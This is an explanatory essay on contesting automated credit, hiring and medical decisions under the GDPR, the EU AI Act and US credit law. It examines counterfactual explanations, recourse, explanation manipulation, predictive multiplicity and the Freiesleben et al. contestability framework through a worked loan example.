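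Two months after the ruling, *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) still described the right to explanation as debated. It also notes that European rules do not specify how to turn these rights into requirements for a system, and that courts could not handle a challenge to every decision. In practice, much will therefore depend on how lenders and public agencies choose to explain their decisions.

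### Whether people are entitled to more than explanations

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already goes further. They read it as arguably giving people the right to see the data used about them, to try the model a limited number of times with other inputs, to learn whether equally good models give different results for them, and to submit facts that the model never considered. Because they have a low opinion of standard explanations such as counterfactuals, they also think that supplying only these should not count as an adequate effort to comply.

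Parts of this have a clear legal basis. The right of access covers the data, and the right to give one's point of view covers new facts, though the organisation need not be persuaded by them. Trying other inputs would show an applicant how different data would change the result, which is the information the CJEU mentioned.

The claim about equally good models is harder to defend. Freiesleben and colleagues base it partly on Recital 71, which calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors. But that instruction concerns how the organisation works and does not imply that an applicant may see the results. The CJEU referred to the procedure actually applied, which does not include models the lender never used. The court's remark about varied data also counts against dismissing counterfactuals as inadequate, at least as a matter of law. Freiesleben and colleagues accept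 that their proposals could be costly and expose company secrets. They reply that the right to contest risks becoming meaningless without such evidence, and that an organisation unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

### The AI Act and American credit law

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers some decisions that Article 22 does not. It applies when an organisation relies on the output of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most credit scoring, even if a person makes the final decision. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the part the system played and of the main elements of the decision. A recital adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. Article 86 does not itself create a right to contest the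 decision, and it does not apply where other EU law already provides for the explanation.

When an American lender refuses an applicant, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender to give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. This applies whether a person or a model made the decision. Saying that she fell short of the qualifying score is not enough. But the lender need not explain how a factor counted against her, and one of the reasons on the regulation's sample form is "excessive obligations in relation to income". This is almost exactly the convincing sentence, with no figures, from which the loan applicant would have learned nothing.

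The Fair Credit Reporting Act would help her more. If the lender relied on a credit report to refuse her, it must name the agency that supplied the report, and she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. If the report listed a false debt of 12, she would see it. American law thus relies on the file to expose this kind of error, much as the GDPR does.

### Changes under negotiation

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to simplify EU digital law. The part on the AI Act moved fastest, and the Council, which represents the member states, gave it final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). dig.watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes a compromise text that would delay certain obligations for high-risk uses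 such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. It is less clear whether Article 86 is delayed too, because it covers only high-risk systems but is in a different chapter from the main obligations.

The GDPR amendments are further behind. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament still had none four days later, as Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The Commission had wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The Council's first compromise draft appeared to drop that idea, and EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

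A later draft of the Council's position, dated 22 June, the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. It also states that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier for lenders to automate refusals, but applicants could still contest them because Article 22(3) covers decisions made under the contract exception.

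The June draft's treatment of access requests might matter more. Organisations can already refuse excessive requests, and the draft would also let them refuse requests made with an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation. Another example in the draft is a request intended "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". A lender facing a lawsuit might argue that an applicant's search for evidence fits that description. The applicant could reply that, according to the CJEU, she has a right to the explanation mainly so that she can contest the decision.

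## Counterfactual explanations and recourse

Counterfactual explanations take little computation, and almost anyone can understand them. The CJEU thought they might be enough to explain a credit profile. But most decisions have many true counterfactuals, and whoever picks which one to send largely determines whether the applicant can find a mistake.

### Finding the nearest counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues treat the task as a search. Let x be the applicant's record, f(x) the model's score for it, and y′ the score she needed. The computer looks for another record, x′, that solves

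min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term grows as the model's score for x′ moves further from the target, and the second measures how far x′ is from her real record. The number λ sets how much weight the first term gets relative to the second. The computer finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. Engineers can run this search with the same software they use to train models, by holding the model's parameters fixed and adjusting the data instead.

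For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a person's value for feature k and the middle value. Dividing by it makes euros comparable with years, since a change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. This distance also favours counterfactuals that alter only one or two features, which are easier to read.

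The choice of distance strongly affects which counterfactuals are found. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. When they used the sum of squared differences as the distance, some counterfactuals contained impossible grades, including an average of −1.6. With the distance above, the counterfactuals changed the exam score and left earlier grades the same. For the two Black students among their five examples, the counterfactual also changed the student's race to white, which showed that the prediction depended on race. But they point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

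The loan applicant scored 0.34 and needed 0.40. She could make up the missing 0.06 with 3 more in income (0.02 × 3), 2 less in debt (0.03 × 2) or 1.2 more years in the job (0.05 × 1.2). Suppose the typical deviation among applicants is 10 for income, 4 for debt and 3 for years in the job. Dividing each change by its deviation gives distances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. Income has the smallest distance, so the lender writes that she would have got the loan with an income of 33. She knows she earns 30, so nothing looks wrong to her.

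Suppose that other applicants' debts vary more, with a typical deviation of 8. The distance for debt drops to 0.25, and the lender writes that she would have got the loan with a debt of 10. She owes 7, so she can see that something is wrong. Nothing about her has changed between the two letters, so whether she discovers the mistake depends on how much other applicants' debts vary.

The debt counterfactual even has an advantage over a copy of her file, because it separates errors that changed the decision from errors that didn't. If she really owed 11, the recorded 12 would be wrong, but the lender would still have been right to refuse her, and a letter mentioning a debt of 10 would give her no reason to appeal. It works less well when the file contains several small errors. With a true income of 32 and a true debt of 11, she would score 0.41 and deserve the loan, but neither letter would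 give her a reason to appeal, because she earns less than 33 and owes more than 10.

Wachter and colleagues describe counterfactuals as a guide for people checking their data, who might otherwise have to go through tens of thousands of entries without knowing which ones affected the decision. They recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals, since a single one may concern data that is correct and that the person cannot change.

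### Advice about the future

Most later research on counterfactuals has been about recourse, which aims to tell people what to do next. A counterfactual is an imperfect guide to action because changing one thing usually changes others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of someone with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender's model approves people whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000, and this person's total is $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a $25,000 raise or $5,000 more in the bank. But if people save 30 percent of their salary, a $10,000 raise is enough, because it also adds $3,000 to the balance and brings the total to 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000.

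Advice can also be useless if changing one feature changes others. A farming team told that its rice would yield more at a higher altitude might move the paddy uphill and find that the predicted yield hasn't changed, because the air there is colder. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if the features a person changes have no effect on the others.

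Their alternative starts from a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the rest. They write an action as do(Xᵢ := aᵢ), which means setting feature i to the value a and letting everything downstream adjust. The search then looks for the cheapest set of actions A for which

h(x_A) ≠ h(x)

where h is the decision and x_A is the person's record after all the knock-on effects. The difficulty is getting the causal model. Wachter and colleagues thought it would be extremely hard to build an accurate one and explain it to the public.

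Someone looking for an error in their data doesn't need a causal model. When a clerk corrects a recorded debt from 12 to 7, the applicant's income stays the same. Wachter and colleagues defend their simpler method on these grounds, arguing that errors in data can reasonably be treated as independent of one another even though the facts the data describe are not. The causal version therefore gives better advice about what to do next, but it is no more useful for checking a past decision.

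Recourse also assumes that the decision was right. According to Huang and Grote, it presumes a cooperative setting, in which the applicant accepts the refusal and trusts the explanation. If she raises her income to 33 as advised, the lender will approve her next application, but the false debt will still be on file and could count against her again. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) say that the trend towards recourse has ethical drawbacks of this sort, and that explanations should aim at understanding instead.

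Recourse may not do good overall, even when the decisions are sound. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2024), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, compare a model's expected errors with and without recourse and find many plausible situations in which recourse does harm. People who follow the advice tend to end up where the model is less certain, so it makes more mistakes about them.

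Recourse and contesting also often call for different features. Recourse tools advise people on what to change, so their designers exclude features that people cannot change, such as race or age. But an applicant who learns that she would have got an interview if she were younger may have grounds for a discrimination complaint. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant, Kenji, who would have got a job with one more year of experience and would also have got it if he were white. They argue that he should be able to rely on the second counterfactual even if the extra year is the smaller change by the company's measure. In their view, a counterfactual gives grounds to contest a decision if it changes a feature the decision-maker is not allowed to use and the decision depends on that feature robustly enough to justify a review.

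The two sets of features overlap more when the problem is a false record. People can pay off debts, so a recourse tool might well list the applicant's debt and expose the error by chance.

### Three people with grounds to object

Huang and Grote test counterfactuals on three cases, each with a different kind of error. In one, Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill service jobs by employers whose hiring algorithm used his score on a personality test. It is hard to see how he could have a case unless the counterfactual "you would have got an interview if you had scored better on the test" is true. Even if it is, he still has to show that his illness lowered his score and was irrelevant to the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs showing that his condition had not affected his performance. Another applicant could receive the same counterfactual and have no such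 reports, so the company cannot tell from its own data which explanation would help whom.

A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a hypothetical vegan patient, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the prediction would have been different if he ate meat. This is a reasonable pattern for the model to have learned, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause anaemia and tiredness. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and people with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron. He can argue that the pattern does not hold for him, provided he knows about iron in vegan diets, the link between iron and fatigue, and the effects of his own condition.

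That argument probably justifies a review, but it does not show that the prediction is wrong. Thalassemia can itself cause anaemia, so Yaojun may be at risk of fatigue for a reason unrelated to his diet. His counterfactual shows that the prediction was based on a bad reason, and a doctor would have to work out whether it is also wrong.

A bank refuses a mortgage to Aisha, who is also invented, because its figure for her debt-to-income ratio is too high. Someone may have mistyped a number, the data may be out of date, or the bank may be using the wrong formula. If she learns what ratio would have got her the mortgage, she can calculate that hers is already lower. But she has the same problem as the loan applicant. Such errors are more or less random, so nobody can arrange in advance for her to get the counterfactual that would expose the error in her case.

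Huang and Grote's simpler remedy is to ask applicants to confirm what the bank has on file. This would catch every such error only if the bank showed Aisha both the ratio and the figures used to calculate it. If the bank sent only her income and debts, she would find both correct and never learn that it had divided them wrongly.

### Why one counterfactual is rarely enough

In each case the useful counterfactual is one of many true ones. Behm might also have got an interview with more work experience, or with a slightly better test score and slightly more experience. Using a common type of model and a well-known set of German credit records with 20 features per person, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every person. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) ran ten counterfactual algorithms on one applicant from an Australian credit dataset and got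 widely varying answers.

Counterfactuals also vary with the choice of model. Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a typical person in the German data with one model and tried them on another that had reached the same decision. Fewer than half still worked. On breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had none, although the two models were about equally accurate. A company's choice between them could determine whether anyone receives a simple explanation.

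Discrimination is especially laborious to check. Huang and Grote consider a rejected applicant who asks whether she would have got an interview if she were white, if she were a man, or if she were a white man. The answers to the first two questions could be no and the answer to the last could be yes, and that alone would be a basis for a complaint. She therefore has to ask about the combination as well as the separate features. With n suspect features, each with one alternative value, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible changes:

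| Suspect features | Changes to check |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,023 |

If the effects of the features simply add up, as they do in the lender's formula, she can test all the suspect features at once by switching each to its most favourable value. If the decision stays the same, no smaller combination would have changed it either. Complex models are attractive partly because they capture effects that do not simply add up, so this shortcut is least reliable for the models people most want to check.

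### When the explainer has something to hide

If dozens of counterfactuals are true, a company can send the one that suits it, a practice Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call explanation hacking. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), researchers commonly judge counterfactuals by how close they are to the original record, how realistic they are, and how few features they change. A lender can usually use one of these criteria to justify its preferred explanation. The paper concludes that such selection is hard to detect, even for an auditor with full access to the procedure.

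A lender can notice that letters about income bring fewer complaints than letters about debt, and send more letters about income, even though it cannot steer an applicant away from a false record it doesn't know about.

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warn that explanations which highlight a few features give decision-makers unchecked power over what people learn. They also see a paradox in the idea that these explanations respect people's autonomy, since even a company trying to pick a helpful one has to make assumptions about the recipient's life. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that companies should give the explanation that best helps people understand why a decision was made. Huang and Grote reply that this could still leave out what a person needs. For example, someone who would have been accepted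 as a member of another race has grounds to object, even if race was not the main reason for the rejection.

A company can also build a model that produces misleading counterfactuals. The usual search starts at a person's record and moves in small steps until no further step helps, so it may miss a nearer solution elsewhere. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, exploited this by training neural networks together with a small, secret alteration to the data. The search ends far from a person's true record, regardless of their group, but ends nearby if the record is first given the secret alteration. In one example, changing a man's age by half a year was enough to produce this effect. A dishonest lender could alter men's records before computing their advice and so give them much easier targets, while an auditor who ran the search on unaltered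 records would find that men and women faced similar targets.

Slack and colleagues tried this on data about violent crime in American communities. With the search method of Wachter and colleagues, the average distance to a favourable prediction was 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the others, which looks fair. After the secret alteration, the distance for the other communities fell twentyfold, to 1.8. On the German credit data, where women were the disadvantaged group, the reduction was only about twofold. The manipulated models were at most 3.3 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones, and some were more accurate.

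Auditors have some defences. When Slack and colleagues started the search from a randomly shifted point, the advantage on the crime data shrank from twentyfold to 1.2-fold, though the manipulated model's accuracy dropped to about 75 percent. Searching over fewer features and using smaller models also helped, again with some loss of accuracy. Slack and colleagues assumed that the company knows which search method the auditor will use, and they tested the attack only on neural networks.

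This is hard to catch from a letter because every counterfactual is still true of the model. A woman who met the target in her letter would get the loan. She has no way of knowing that a man in her position would have received an easier target, and her explanation would pass a test of faithfulness.

Attribution methods have similar weaknesses. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes discriminatory models for which LIME and another popular method, SHAP, consistently gave explanations that looked fair. It also reports a theoretical result that, under natural assumptions, no such method can distinguish every unfair model from a fair one. The survey treats this as a limit on what auditors can guarantee, but does not conclude that auditing explanations is useless.

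Bordt and colleagues do reach roughly that conclusion about explanations computed after a decision, when the two sides have opposed interests. They doubt that a complex model has a single true reason for a decision, so they see no way to settle which explanation is correct. The company chooses the explanation method, its settings, the model, and often the data used for comparison, and each choice can change the explanation without anyone being able to call it wrong. An outside examiner could check whether the explanations match the model, but only by running test cases through it. An examiner with that access might as well ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing how the model treats men and women.

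This is persuasive when an examiner is looking for patterns across many people, but less so for the loan applicant, who knows what she owes. If the lender truthfully tells her that she would have got the loan with a debt of 10, that exposes the error, whatever the lender's motives. But the lender can send a different true statement instead. That seems to be a reason to take the choice of statement away from the lender, but not yet to give up on counterfactuals.

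### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote propose to do this by letting decision subjects query the model themselves, up to some limit, with help from a caseworker. Behm could ask what would have happened with a better test score, and then with a different race. He would not have to settle for being told that he would have got the job with a PhD, which might be true but would not help him. Wachter and colleagues had earlier suggested software through which individuals or trusted auditors could request counterfactuals, and they mention an even earlier proposal to let consumers enter hypothetical changes to their credit histories and see the effect.

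The most useful way for the loan applicant to check for false records is to enter her actual income, debt and years in the job and ask for a decision. If the answer is yes, the lender must have used different values. This takes one question, works whichever entry is wrong, and would also catch the pair of small errors that neither counterfactual revealed. But she must know her own value for every feature, which is easy with three features and may be impossible with hundreds, some of them calculated by a credit agency.

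Other errors require more insight. Huang and Grote compare the decision subject to a patient with unexplained headaches, who knows his own life well but not which part of it is relevant. A doctor can get further by asking the right questions. Similarly, a caseworker who heard about Behm's illness might suggest asking about the personality test, and one with medical training might tell Yaojun to ask about his diet and diagnosis. Caseworkers could also use earlier disputes to learn where a model tends to go wrong. If the number of questions were limited, they would have to decide whether to pursue the most likely suspicion first or spread the questions across different kinds of features. To help them, Huang and Grote suggest expanding the model card, a short public document about a model, to list the features that matter most on average.

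The questions are limited because the answers give away information. If the lender returned a score each time, any applicant could recover its whole formula with four questions, one about her own record and three that each change a different entry. Yes-or-no answers would slow this down without preventing it. Wachter and colleagues had recommended counterfactuals partly because they are less likely than fuller disclosure to reveal trade secrets, but *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that counterfactuals can reveal enough for the recipient to steal or game a model. Answers can also expose sensitive information about other people. Techniques for protecting privacy work only if the number of questions is limited, but someone with ten suspect features may have 1,023 combinations to try. Huang and Grote accept this trade-off and would settle it according to what is at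 stake.

Explanations can also make decisions easier to game. An applicant who learns how much her debt matters might move some of it into a relative's name for a month, which would raise her score without making her more likely to repay. Huang and Grote note that privileged people find such strategies easier, so more openness could widen inequality over time. Some of the questions people need to ask to contest a decision carry less risk. Asking about one's true record gives little help to anyone planning to falsify it, and applicants can't change their race in response to an explanation. Behm's question is riskier, since applicants who knew the score they needed on a personality test could tailor their answers.

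Some of these drawbacks would shrink if the caseworker asked the questions and passed on only what was relevant to the dispute. The caseworker could ask far more questions than a lender would allow the public to ask. Someone would have to pay for this, and a caseworker employed by the lender might share its reluctance to find mistakes. The lender would also have to keep a copy of the model it used, because companies update their models and a newer model's answers might not apply to the old decision. Huang and Grote offer the scheme as one possible form of support. They do not test how well it works or say what level of drawbacks is tolerable.

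A counterfactual can vary only what the model already includes. If the hospital's model has no entry for thalassemia, Yaojun won't get an answer that takes his condition into account, however many questions he asks about his diet. He would need some other kind of evidence that the prediction is wrong for him.

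## What evidence shows that a decision was wrong

If Yaojun tells the hospital about his thalassemia, someone there has to decide whether a diagnosis missing from the model is a good enough reason to change the prediction. Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that they think should reverse a decision, and explain why ordinary explanations are not among them.

### Four levels of contestability

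Freiesleben and colleagues build on their distinction between a normatively correct decision, which fits whether the applicant would in fact repay, and an epistemically correct one, d(x), which fits what her true features x warrant at the lender's threshold τ. The lender has only an estimate of her probability of repaying, p̂, and a record of her features, x̃, which may contain mistakes. Its actual decision is therefore

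d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

A decision can be correct in one sense and incorrect in the other. If a lender's threshold for approval is a 0.40 probability of repayment, refusing everyone whose true probability is 0.39 is epistemically correct, although 39 in 100 of them would have repaid. Refusing an applicant whose true probability is 0.45 is an epistemic error, even if she would have gone bankrupt within a year.

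Freiesleben and colleagues derive four levels of contestability from these definitions, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top. "Similar" here means within a chosen distance ε of the person's recorded features.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match the fact, such as whether she would repay | Overruling evidence |
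| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not match what her true features warrant | Wrong feature values, predictive multiplicity |
| Somewhere contestability | The model's decision about some similar person is epistemically incorrect | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability for some similar person is off | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

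If her record is accurate, an epistemic error about her is also an error in her neighbourhood, and any wrong decision there requires a wrong probability. The reverse does not follow, because a lender can admit that its model is wrong about somebody similar to her and still be right about her. Most models are wrong somewhere, so the two lower levels give her little basis for a challenge.

### Why explanations stop short

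An explanation describes what the model does, so it can expose an error only if it conflicts with something the reader knows about the world. Freiesleben and colleagues consider three kinds of intuition. Continuity means that very similar people should get the same decision. Monotonicity means that a change in one feature, such as a higher income, should never count against someone. Under a reason rule, certain features are enough to settle the decision.

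All three intuitions have exceptions. A lender may treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently because only the 18-year-old can legally sign, and a very high income may come from unstable self-employment. But the argument against explanations does not depend on such exceptions. It is about what a conflict with an intuition proves when the intuition is correct.

One example uses the German credit records. A decision tree refused an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have approved a loan of 1,382. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight, as if borrowing more made an applicant safer. Something is clearly wrong with this model, which was right on 68 percent of test cases. Approving everyone would have done slightly better, because 70 percent of applicants in the data were good risks. But the applicant cannot tell whether the mistake was to refuse the smaller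 loan or to approve the larger one.

The theorem on counterfactuals generalises this. If two similar people deserve the same decision and the model gives them different ones, one of the two decisions is wrong. That proves somewhere contestability, but the wrong decision may be the other person's rather than that of the person contesting.

LIME provides weaker evidence that a decision was wrong. Suppose that increasing a feature can never lower the true probability, but LIME gives the feature a negative weight, w. LIME's line then falls as the feature increases. The non-falling curve closest to that line is flat, and its mean squared error from the line equals the variance of w times the feature. If LIME's line fits the model more closely than that, the model's probabilities must be wrong somewhere nearby. The proof requires that LIME vary the features independently and stay within the distance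 ε. Even then, every decision in the neighbourhood may be correct.

Suppose a correct reason rule guarantees approval, while an anchor guarantees refusal except in a share δ of cases. If more than δ of the nearby cases satisfy both the rule and the anchor, the exceptions cannot account for all of them, so the model must wrongly refuse someone.

The paper's appendix uses an invented model with one feature, x, between 0 and 1, to show the difference between an error near a person's case and an error about that person. The true probability of repaying is x and the threshold is 0.5, so the lender should approve people with x above 0.5. But the model's estimate rises as 2x up to the midpoint and then falls as 2 − 2x, so it approves people with x between 0.25 and 0.75.

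An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is correctly refused. A neighbour at 0.26 gets 0.52 and is wrongly approved. (The paper puts the neighbour at 0.25, exactly on the threshold, where the model would also refuse.) The applicant is right that the two deserve the same decision, but the error is in the neighbour's favour, so he has no grounds to contest his own refusal. An applicant at 0.80 also gets an estimate of 0.40, but her refusal is badly wrong. She too would learn that someone very similar, at 0.74, would have got the loan.

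LIME's output is even weaker evidence that a decision was wrong. In the same model, LIME's line fits perfectly around x = 0.60 but slopes down, while the true probability rises. At x = 0.55, the model estimates a probability of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.55. Yet the model correctly approves everyone with x between 0.5 and 0.7.

These results are more limited than the title *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* suggests. The one on counterfactuals narrows the error down to two known decisions, but it is hard to know whether continuity applies. Any threshold separates people who are almost alike. If the threshold is 0.40, even a perfect model will refuse someone at 0.39 and approve someone at 0.41. To know that she and her near neighbour deserve the same decision, an applicant would almost have to know what the decision should be.

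The result on anchors has a gap when a correct reason rule covers the applicant herself and guarantees approval. The rule and the refusal are then enough to prove the decision wrong, and she does not need the anchor. The paper's counterexample avoids this case by using a person the rule does not cover. The applicant does, however, need a rule that nobody can reasonably dispute. The paper's own example, that applicants with a long loan and enough savings should be accepted, is open to reasonable dispute.

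The three theorems also leave out the most useful thing the explanation did in the refused-loan example, which was to let the applicant compare the debt of 10 in the lender's letter with her actual debt of 7. They don't cover discrimination either, because Freiesleben and colleagues set ethical objections aside. A model that uses race might predict accurately and so be epistemically correct. Kenji, the job applicant in Huang and Grote's example, could still object to its decision, because his objection is the counterfactual about race itself.

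### Predictive multiplicity

Training a model involves many choices. Some draw on knowledge of the subject, some follow convention, and some are arbitrary, such as the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting point. Different choices produce a different model, which may be just as accurate overall but decide some cases differently. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity and call the collection of equally good models a Rashomon set. If nothing favours one model over the rest, a person who was refused by one model but would be approved by half of them can fairly complain that her refusal was a matter of luck.

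Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a model drawn at random from the set is epistemically wrong about her with a probability of at least

min(share of models that approve her, share of models that refuse her).

Suppose 30 of 100 equally good models approve her and 70 refuse her. Only one decision is correct, so either the 30 or the 70 are wrong. At least 30 of the 100 are wrong about her, and the estimated bound is 0.30. The theorem assumes that her record is accurate.

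The bound describes a model drawn at random, before anyone knows what it decides. Her lender has already used a particular model, which refused her, so the bound does not mean that there is a 30 percent chance that the refusal was wrong. Either the 30 models that would have approved her are wrong, or her lender's model and the 69 others that would have refused her are wrong, and counting the models does not show which.

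The bound also doesn't depend on which way the majority went. It is 0.30 whether 70 models refuse her and 30 approve or 70 approve and 30 refuse, although a refusal looks more doubtful when most models would have approved, at least if the models are usually right. She would learn more from the two counts. Because the smaller share can never exceed one half, the bound can never show that a decision was more likely wrong than right. Freiesleben and colleagues include multiplicity among the evidence that can justify a reversal, but without further assumptions it seems better suited to justifying a review.

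### A fair sample of models

Anyone who wants to report disagreement among equally good models must first find those models. Listing all of them is generally infeasible, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes, so they have to pick a sample. A lender could train a hundred nearly identical models and truthfully report that they all agree. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the sample drawn at random from all the plausible, high-performing models, without regard to the applicant's features.

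Some researchers count models as equally good if the same selection process could have produced them. More often, researchers include every model whose accuracy is within some tolerance of a reference model's. The choice of tolerance depends on the application, according to *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), and a wide tolerance can admit much less accurate models. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) allowed 10 percentage points when predicting whether people had jobs. Their best model was right about 78 percent of the time, so a model that was right 68 percent of the time also qualified. A lender could reasonably object if such a model were used to question its decisions.

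Frohnapfel and colleagues measure the same quantity as the bound and call it the conflict ratio. They first tested it on artificial data in which half the cases were essentially coin tosses, with a true ratio of 0.5. When they trained 10,000 models on the same data, the models behaved too much alike, and the measured ratio was clearly too low. With 200 models, each trained on a different random resample of the data, the measured ratio was much closer to the true one. A lender that changes only the random seed may therefore find little disagreement between models even when there is a lot.

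Small samples understate disagreement too. Suppose the equally good models are evenly split over an applicant and the lender trains two of them. The two will agree half the time, giving an estimate of 0, and disagree half the time, giving 0.5. The average estimate is therefore 0.25, half the true figure of 0.5.

Even a fair sample can miss errors that all the models share. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models to read medical images, in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. The share of images on which a group disagreed ranged from 1.2 percent for blood cells to 50 percent for breast ultrasounds, and also depended on the type of model. In some cases, notably among the chest X-rays, every model in a group got the same image wrong, so the bound for that patient would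 be zero despite the wrong diagnosis.

Heavy disagreement can also mean that the models could be improved. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) shows that if two models differ substantially about many people, the disagreement can be used to improve at least one of them. If one model gives a group of borrowers a 70 percent chance of repaying and the other gives them 30 percent, the group's actual repayment rate will show that at least one is wrong. With enough data, two parties acting in good faith can remove most large disagreements this way, though they still won't have a correct probability for any one person. A lender would struggle to get this data, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

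### Wrong feature values

Applicants are in a stronger position when the lender's record about them is false. A lender may have an outdated job status, count the same debt twice, or attach someone else's court judgment to an applicant with the same name. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision is epistemically contestable if the model is epistemically correct, the applicant can prove that her true features are x rather than the recorded x̃, and d̂(x) differs from d̂(x̃).

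In the case of the refused loan, for example, the applicant's bank statement proves that she owes 7, and with that figure the lender's own formula puts her above the threshold of 0.40.

However, the false debt figure shows that the refusal was wrong only if the rest of her record is accurate. If the lender reopened the file and discovered that she earned 25 instead of 30, her score would be 0.50 − 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.39, and the refusal would stand even though the debt figure was false. Some features also have no single true value. A self-employed person's monthly income may vary so much that two honest people would record it differently.

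Freiesleben and colleagues argue that someone contesting a decision can assume the model is correct, because the lender could deny this only by doubting the model it relies on. That is a good answer to this lender, but it doesn't prove that the corrected decision is right, since no real model is correct about everybody. If the model overrates people with debts of about 7, the lender will correct the record and then make a bad loan.

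The assumption also conflicts with the argument from multiplicity. An applicant who argues that the lender chose its model arbitrarily cannot easily treat the same model's result for her corrected record as authoritative. She could avoid this conflict by asking the lender to run the corrected record through all the equally good models. If nearly all of them approve her, the choice of model hardly matters.

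### Overruling evidence

Yaojun's complaint is that the hospital's model lacks a relevant feature. His record may still be accurate, and the model may be as good as its features allow. Freiesleben and colleagues call additional information "overruling evidence" if taking it into account changes the epistemically correct decision. In their main example, a professor suspects a student of cheating on an essay, then changes his mind when she produces dated drafts, handwritten notes and a version history. His suspicion may have been reasonable when he had only the essay, but it no longer is.

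They base this on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's 1947 principle of total evidence, that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They also offer a theorem that if a decision-maker knows the true probabilities both with and without the extra features, using those features never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions.

The theorem is guaranteed to hold only for a threshold of 0.5. For example, a lender with a threshold of 0.40 refuses 100 applicants who each have a 39 percent chance of repaying, and on average is wrong about the 39 who would have repaid. If new evidence divides the applicants into two groups of 50, with chances of 45 and 33 percent, the lender approves the first group, of whom 27.5 on average will default, and refuses the second, of whom 16.5 on average would have repaid. The expected number of mistakes rises from 39 to 44.

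The theorem holds if mistakes are weighted by how bad the lender considers them. A threshold of 0.40 makes sense for a lender that considers refusing a good payer 1.5 times as bad as lending to someone who defaults. With those weights, the weighted total of mistakes falls from 58.5 to 52.25. The extra evidence therefore helps the lender, even though it makes more mistakes overall, because it refuses fewer good payers.

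In practice, the main obstacle is that nobody has a model that includes the new evidence. The hospital cannot look up the risk of fatigue for vegans with thalassemia, so Yaojun has to argue that his diagnosis lowers his risk enough to change the prediction, and a doctor may not be persuaded. Freiesleben and colleagues expect a negotiation, and think decision-makers should be most open to one when the model predicts poorly or the case is uncertain. People also choose what to submit, so a borrower may mention an inheritance and leave out a divorce. The theorem does not cover such selective evidence, because it assumes that the decision-maker sees the extra features whatever they show.

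Some decisions are wrong even though no evidence available at the time could have shown it. For example, a lender may refuse an applicant because all the evidence suggests she will default, but she then wins the lottery. The refusal was normatively incorrect because she would have repaid the loan.

### When the decision-maker resists

The framework assumes that a decision-maker will reverse a decision once someone shows that it departs from the decision-maker's own principles. Freiesleben and colleagues expect most disputes to be settled by negotiation, out of court. They acknowledge that interests often conflict, and leave open who would then provide the evidence and who would mediate.

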